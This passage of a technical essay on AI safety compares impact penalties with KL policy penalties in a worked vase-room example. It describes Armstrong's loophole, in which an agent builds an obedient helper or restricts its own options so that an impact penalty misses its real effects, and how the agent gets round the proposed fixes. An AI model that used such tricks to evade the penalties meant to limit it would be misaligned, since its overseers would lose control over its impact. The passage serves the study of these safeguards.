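A penalty on losses works better. If the robot has to give the helper its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button, so the auxiliary value falls to zero and the robot incurs the full penalty. It can avoid this only by building a helper that obeys it. With a penalty on all changes, the robot needs enough control over the helper to keep the value from falling, but not enough to raise it. It would have this with a helper that stays exactly eight moves from the red button unless ordered to go there.

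| Changes penalised | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | defeated | holds |
| Gains only | defeated | mostly defeated |
| All changes | defeated | mostly defeated |

Armstrong concludes that the loophole does more damage to attainable utility preservation than to relative reachability, which aims to preserve the agent's abilities, not limit them. But in the gridworlds, both measures performed best with the stepwise baseline, the baseline more exposed to the loophole.

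An agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. The helper is the clearest case of this general weakness. If the robot could lock its steering while walking, it could itself go straight past the red button, because it would be unable to turn towards the button.

### Replies to the objection

An obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the robot's own, but that requires defining a helper. Armstrong imagines the robot rolling a boulder down the corridor to hit the blue button. He sees no principled difference between a boulder kept on course by its momentum and a helper kept on course by its program.

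Another reply is to choose auxiliary goals that building a helper is bound to affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objects that the penalty for building the helper has to exceed the penalty for doing the task without one, and that a capable helper can adjust the auxiliary values more precisely than ordinary actions can.

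A third proposal, from an AI-safety forum, uses the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal and penalises only increases. The argument is that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, so it can't hide a useful gain from this measure. Armstrong found a way round that as well. The robot programs the helper to hold it up for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work immediately if construction finishes a turn late. Carrying on then leads to the same expected reward as pausing for a turn, so it incurs no penalty. The proposal also gives up protection against ordinary side effects. When the SafeLife researchers used the task reward as the auxiliary goal, the agent caused about as much damage as PPO.

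How much the objection matters depends on how capable the agent is. Armstrong's example is theoretical, and the agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could not build a helper. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong replies that a more intelligent agent would also have many more ways to satisfy them, and that it needs only a lower penalty than the alternatives, not a penalty of zero.

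Turner has become less hopeful about using the method on very powerful systems. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he presents it as a way to reduce impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. In the AXRP interview, he still thought it could help with practical problems such as robots breaking things, and with getting an agent to accept being switched off. It does little to stop an agent from manipulating people, and he would not call a sufficiently capable agent of this kind corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. He also expected competition to weaken the safeguard, because firms that could choose how much impact to allow would keep allowing a little more.

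### Language-model agents

An agent that edits files and sends messages can cause far more kinds of side effects than a robot in a gridworld, but it has no ready-made estimate of how well it could pursue each of several other goals. Researchers have mostly tested such agents for side effects rather than training them to avoid them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists several tests. ToolEmu replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so risky actions have no real consequences. R-Judge checks whether a model recognises a risky series of actions, and AgentHarm measures how readily agents carry out harmful tasks.

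Some recent work penalises only the side effects that designers have specified. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with a penalty for breaking rules, such as the requirement to read something before changing it. Nearly every episode on these tasks was then free of violations, and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, but the 4-billion-parameter model rarely solved the tasks with or without it.

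*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do each other favours at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. This kind of penalty requires designers to name each harm, which attainable utility preservation was meant to avoid.

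Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds directly on the method. It ranks five values: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having low impact and, last, doing the task. The low-impact value extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person may want to turn the agent off. Under a strict ranking, task reward can decide only between actions that tie on the four values above it, so the agent's usefulness depends heavily on how finely the impact term distinguishes between actions.

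*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers and adjusts the penalty weight during use to keep violations near a chosen rate. None of these papers reports training a frontier language model with an attainable-utility penalty.

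## Policy penalties and impact penalties compared on one task

Researchers have mostly tested impact penalties in gridworlds and KL penalties on language models and simulated robots, so the results are seldom directly comparable. We can compare the two penalties directly on a task small enough to work out by hand.

### The vase room with informed defaults

This comparison reuses the earlier task, which Krakovna and colleagues also use as their first example of a side effect. A robot earns a fixed reward for reaching a door. The direct route takes three moves and breaks a vase, while the detour takes five and leaves it intact. The layout and numbers are invented for illustration.

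Under a uniform default, breaking the vase had the smaller KL penalty because the route was shorter. Suppose the default is instead based on how careful people cross rooms that contain vases. It goes round the vase 90% of the time, breaks it 0.1% of the time and otherwise does something else, such as staying put. A robot that always goes round then diverges from the default by −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and one that always breaks the vase diverges by −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. If both routes earn the same reward, the best policy takes the detour 900 times as often as it breaks the vase, whatever the penalty weight β.

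Now suppose the records come from equally careful people in rooms without vases. They walk straight to the door 90% of the time and take the longer way 5% of the time. In a room with a vase, the penalty under this default is 0.11 nats for walking straight and breaking the vase, and 3.0 nats for taking the longer way and avoiding it. The best policy breaks the vase 18 times for every time it takes the longer way, and raising β doesn't change that ratio.

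Adding rooms with vases to the records helps little if the default policy can't observe the vase. If one room in ten has a vase, it goes straight 81% of the time and round 13.5% of the time, so the penalty is 0.21 nats for breaking the vase and 2.0 nats for going round it. The two penalties become equal only when 49% of the rooms have vases.

The impact measures require a description of the room. The direct route has two squares between the start and the door, with the vase on the first, and the detour has four. The robot can be on any of the eight squares if the vase is broken, or on any square except the vase's if it is intact, which makes 15 states. In the baseline, the robot stays at the start and the vase stays intact. Each route counts as a single choice.

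With no discounting, the detour has a relative reachability penalty of zero, because the robot can always walk back. Breaking the vase makes the seven intact states permanently unreachable, so its penalty is 7/15, or 0.47. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, the penalties are 0.011 for the detour and 0.455 for breaking the vase.

In the attainable utility calculation, the robot has three auxiliary goals: watering the flowers in the vase from a neighbouring square, returning to the start to recharge, and reaching the door. Each gives a reward of 1 when achieved, discounted by 0.99 per move. Going round the vase lowers the value of watering from 1 to 0.99, while the direct route breaks the vase and lowers it to zero. Either route lowers the value of recharging by 0.03 and raises the value of reaching the door by 0.03. The average absolute change is 0.023 for the detour and 0.353 for the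 direct route.

| Penalty | Going round | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| KL, default from rooms with vases | 0.11 | 6.9 |
| KL, default from rooms without vases | 3.0 | 0.11 |
| Relative reachability | 0.011 | 0.455 |
| Attainable utility | 0.023 | 0.353 |

The KL rows are in nats and the others are not, so the figures are comparable only within a family. The direct route would need an extra reward of 6.8β under the first default, or 0.44λ under relative reachability, to be as attractive as the detour. Under the second default, the designers would have to deduct 2.9β for breakage just to make the two routes equally likely.

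### Where the information about the vase comes from

The impact measures favour the detour only because their description of the room includes the vase. If the states recorded only the robot's position, both routes would end in the same state and have the same relative reachability penalty, about 0.01. Without the flower-watering goal, the attainable utility penalty would be 0.030 for both routes. An impact penalty can therefore fail to protect a vase that is missing from its states or goals, just as a KL penalty can if the vase is missing from the records used to form the default policy.

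Armstrong and Levinstein hope that tracking billions of variables can make up for not knowing what matters. The variables need not be valuable or even precisely defined, so long as a powerful AI could not gain control of the world without disturbing some of them. The list must leave out anything that would change just from switching the AI on, such as the AI's own electricity use, but it could include the whole county's use if the AI's share were too small to notice. The list is meant to catch sweeping changes, not small ones like a broken vase, which would barely affect a variable such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

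A KL penalty needs neither a list nor a model of consequences, but it can't distinguish harmful from harmless novelty. Suppose the robot goes round the vase in reverse, which the careful default does once in a thousand times. This incurs a KL penalty of 6.9 nats, the same as breaking the vase, while both impact measures treat it as an ordinary detour. Relatedly, Krakovna and colleagues say that quantilizers can help prevent side effects but provide no way to quantify them.

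*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) proves that a policy penalty can guarantee little without outside information. The theorem concerns a model whose reward comes from an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the labels of the accepted answers were swapped, so that the wrong ones became correct and the correct ones wrong, the checker's verdicts and everything else recorded during training would stay the same. Any correction computed from that record that makes wrong answers rarer under one labelling therefore makes correct answers rarer under the other. This applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the checker, and limits how far the policy moves without determining the direction.

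The vase room has the same ambiguity. A second room could have an empty box on the direct route and wet cement on the detour. With the same default and reward, a KL-penalised robot would behave identically in both rooms. A default learned from people who knew about vases does contain information about harm, which is why it favours the detour by 900 to 1, but the theorem allows every possible labelling, including ones in which careful people were wrong to go round.

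Moya and colleagues obtain the missing information from audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. In their language-model experiment, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar use for impact penalties, in which a high penalty signals that the designer should give feedback and is not simply deducted from the reward.

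The data-processing inequality guarantees that a policy whose actions are close to the default's also has outcomes close to the default's. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality inside a robot's controller to relate its random inputs to its movements. The reversing robot shows that similar outcomes don't guarantee similar actions. Even a small divergence from the default can allow harm. A robot needs a divergence of 0.11 nats to go round the vase every time, and the same divergence would let it break the vase 3.9% of the time, 39 times as often as the careful default does.

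### Failures that occur in both families

A default learned in rooms without vases has the same fault as an inaction baseline in a moving car: it treats a harmful course of action as normal. For the car, Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe and using it to generate the baseline, but they warn that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. It would also require a trustworthy rule for acting, which a KL penalty needs from the start.

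An impact penalty that counts only losses does not penalise an agent for ending up better off than a bad baseline. If the car would crash under the baseline, for example, the agent incurs no penalty for keeping it on the road. KL divergence counts departures from the default policy in every direction, so acting carefully incurs a penalty of 3.0 nats under the second default.

Penalties in both families can also come at the wrong time. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher could stay silent with almost no further penalty after its first few empty messages, and a penalty with a stepwise baseline does not count a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Both references depend on what the agent has already done. Inaction rollouts reduce the problem for impact penalties by using a model to simulate later effects. A KL penalty has no such model, so the remedy has to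 be a default that does not come to assign high probability to the bad behaviour, such as the pessimistic imitator.

Some training methods move the reference during training. *ARMOR* resets it to the best model so far, so the penalty discourages departures from that model rather than from a weaker early one. The stepwise baseline has a similar purpose, since it stops penalising the agent for rescuing a vase once the rescue is over. In both cases the agent keeps its gains, but the penalty no longer measures the total change since the start.

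The consequences differ, however. Write R0, R1 and R2 for the reachability of some state at the start, after one step and after two. Then

max(R0 − R2, 0) ≤ max(R0 − R1, 0) + max(R1 − R2, 0).

In a world that changes only when the agent acts, stepwise relative reachability penalties therefore add up to at least the whole loss since the start, so an agent can't reduce the total by doing the damage in small stages. KL divergences don't have this property. In the three-plan example, the divergences over five rounds with resets summed to 0.95 nats, but the final policy was 6.36 nats from the original. The stepwise baseline does worse in a world that changes by itself, where it gives the agent no reason to close a door to stop the wind from breaking a vase.

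Either penalty makes the agent less useful if its weight is too large. As λ grows, the robot in the vase room stays at the start and never does its task. As β grows, the robot copies its default policy. If that default comes from rooms without vases, the robot usually reaches the door but breaks the vase 90% of the time. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, a KL weight of 1.0 acted as a uniform penalty on every departure from the reference. Inaction is the safer extreme in the vase room, but in a moving car it would be better to copy a competent driver.

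Unlimited reward errors can outweigh both penalties. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that made an error above one million once in a thousand attempts gained about 2,000 in reward with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Relative reachability is never more than 1, so even if each such error caused the greatest possible loss of reachability, the expected penalty would rise by only 0.001λ per step. Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement of a ceiling on the task reward is therefore relevant to both kinds of penalty.

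Armstrong's helper is also a problem for both kinds of penalty. Once the helper is running, its actions do not count towards the divergence of the robot that built it, so the robot incurs a KL penalty only for building and releasing it. If the default policy releases such a helper once in a million times, the penalty for releasing it is 13.8 nats, whereas the attainable-utility penalty could fall to zero in Armstrong's example.

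### Failures without a counterpart

Offsetting has no equivalent under a KL penalty. An agent can reduce a later impact penalty by restoring the baseline, as when it puts a rescued vase back on the belt, but no later action can cancel the KL divergence of its earlier ones. Interference in the Sushi world has no direct equivalent either. The KL penalty does not depend on whether the sushi survives, so the agent has no reason to stop someone eating the sushi unless the default policy does so or the reward favours it.

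Impact penalties, unlike KL penalties, also have a problem with chaotic consequences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so lead to the birth of a different person. A sufficiently detailed impact measure could penalise this action heavily, whereas the KL penalty would be small because people lift their fingers all the time.

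Lindner and colleagues draw a related distinction between typical actions, which are useful for many tasks, and atypical ones. If moving about has chaotic effects, an impact penalty can stop the agent from working at all. Chaotic effects from firing a weapon matter less, since few tasks require firing one. They define "typical" only informally, but a default policy's action probabilities would provide a measure. A designer could use those probabilities to reduce the impact penalty on ordinary actions, although this would also reduce it for a familiar action with a new and harmful effect, such as walking straight ahead when a vase is in the way.

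A drawback of KL penalties is that, in long tasks, they add up over many small departures from the default policy, even if those departures affect only the quality of the work. An impact penalty depends on the results, not on how many unusual decisions led to them.

### Combining the two penalties

Designers could simply subtract both penalties. If d is the impact of a route, the best policy becomes

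π*(route) ∝ π0(route) · exp[(reward − λ · d)/β].

With the default from rooms without vases and the relative reachability figures above, the odds of breaking the vase against going round it are 18 · exp(−0.444 · λ/β). The odds are even at λ = 6.5β and fall to 1 in 100 at about λ = 17β. A heavier KL penalty therefore requires a heavier impact penalty to correct the default's mistake. With the default from rooms with vases, both penalties favour the detour, and the odds are 900 to 1 in its favour even without the impact penalty.

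A limited literature search found no study that directly tests a KL penalty against relative reachability or attainable utility. The closest work found, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), turns an impact signal into a default policy. A "safe agent" trains on side effects alone. A separate agent then learns the task and is penalised when its action probabilities differ from the safe agent's. The safe agent can be reused for another task without further training.

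Miret and colleagues tried an approximate Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. They did not use KL divergence because it can be infinite, is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality. With the careful default in the vase room, the Jensen-Shannon penalty is 0.036 for going round and 0.69 for breaking the vase. If the default broke the vase once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, the KL penalty for breakage would double to 13.8, but the Jensen-Shannon penalty would remain about 0.69. The bound avoids numerical problems but removes KL's guarantee that an agent with a finite penalty never does what the default never does.

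The experiments used SafeLife tasks that involved either removing red cells or building patterns, in levels that were static or changed by themselves. They compared the method with the simple impact penalty from *SafeLife 1.0*, which deducts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state, except those containing the agent or its goals. In static levels, agents that used a safe agent from another task matched or beat agents trained with the impact penalty on speed and task performance. On the removal task, however, the impact penalty led to slightly fewer side effects and slightly lower performance.

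This is encouraging evidence that a default policy can carry knowledge of side effects from one task to another, but the comparison is inconclusive. Results depended strongly on the penalty weights, and Miret and colleagues reported the settings they judged best instead of the full trade-off between performance and side effects. They evaluated agents on 100 levels kept out of training, but also used test levels to choose the best version of each agent, which tends to inflate the scores. The safe agent also inherits any flaw in the side-effect signal it learned from.

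*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar idea in a gridworld. It trains one policy to seek goals and another to avoid punishment, then uses each as a fixed default for the other kind of agent. With a weak KL penalty, the goal-seeking agent behaves much as it would with none. Its default policy was trained to avoid harm, but only harms that the designers had marked with a punishment.

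A more explicit combination appears in Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent does not maximise a reward. The user specifies an acceptable range for several expected totals, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, and the agent can use its remaining freedom to act more safely. One proposed criterion is KL divergence from a default policy. Another is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is the largest entropy that any policy could give the future sequence of states, and it satisfies

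H(s) = ln Σ exp H(s, a),

where H(s, a) is the corresponding entropy after action a. Dima and colleagues suggest adding the criteria together with weights and making actions with lower totals more likely. They advise against always choosing the lowest total, because, as with quantilizers, an action picked at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

Disordering potential would not protect the vase. If each move has only one possible result and the robot has k moves available in every state, the potential with T steps left is T · ln k, whether the vase is intact or broken. The criterion is better suited to keeping the robot out of states where a failure could have highly unpredictable effects. The paper proposes these safety criteria without testing them.

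Lindner and colleagues proposed comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. This would also connect the two families, because the penalty would be a divergence between the probabilities of future states under the agent's actions and under the baseline's. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did this, though Laidlaw and colleagues' later penalty on occupancy measures comes close. A divergence penalty of this kind would still treat a broken vase as normal if the default often broke vases, and it would not penalise a permanent change more than an equally unusual temporary one.
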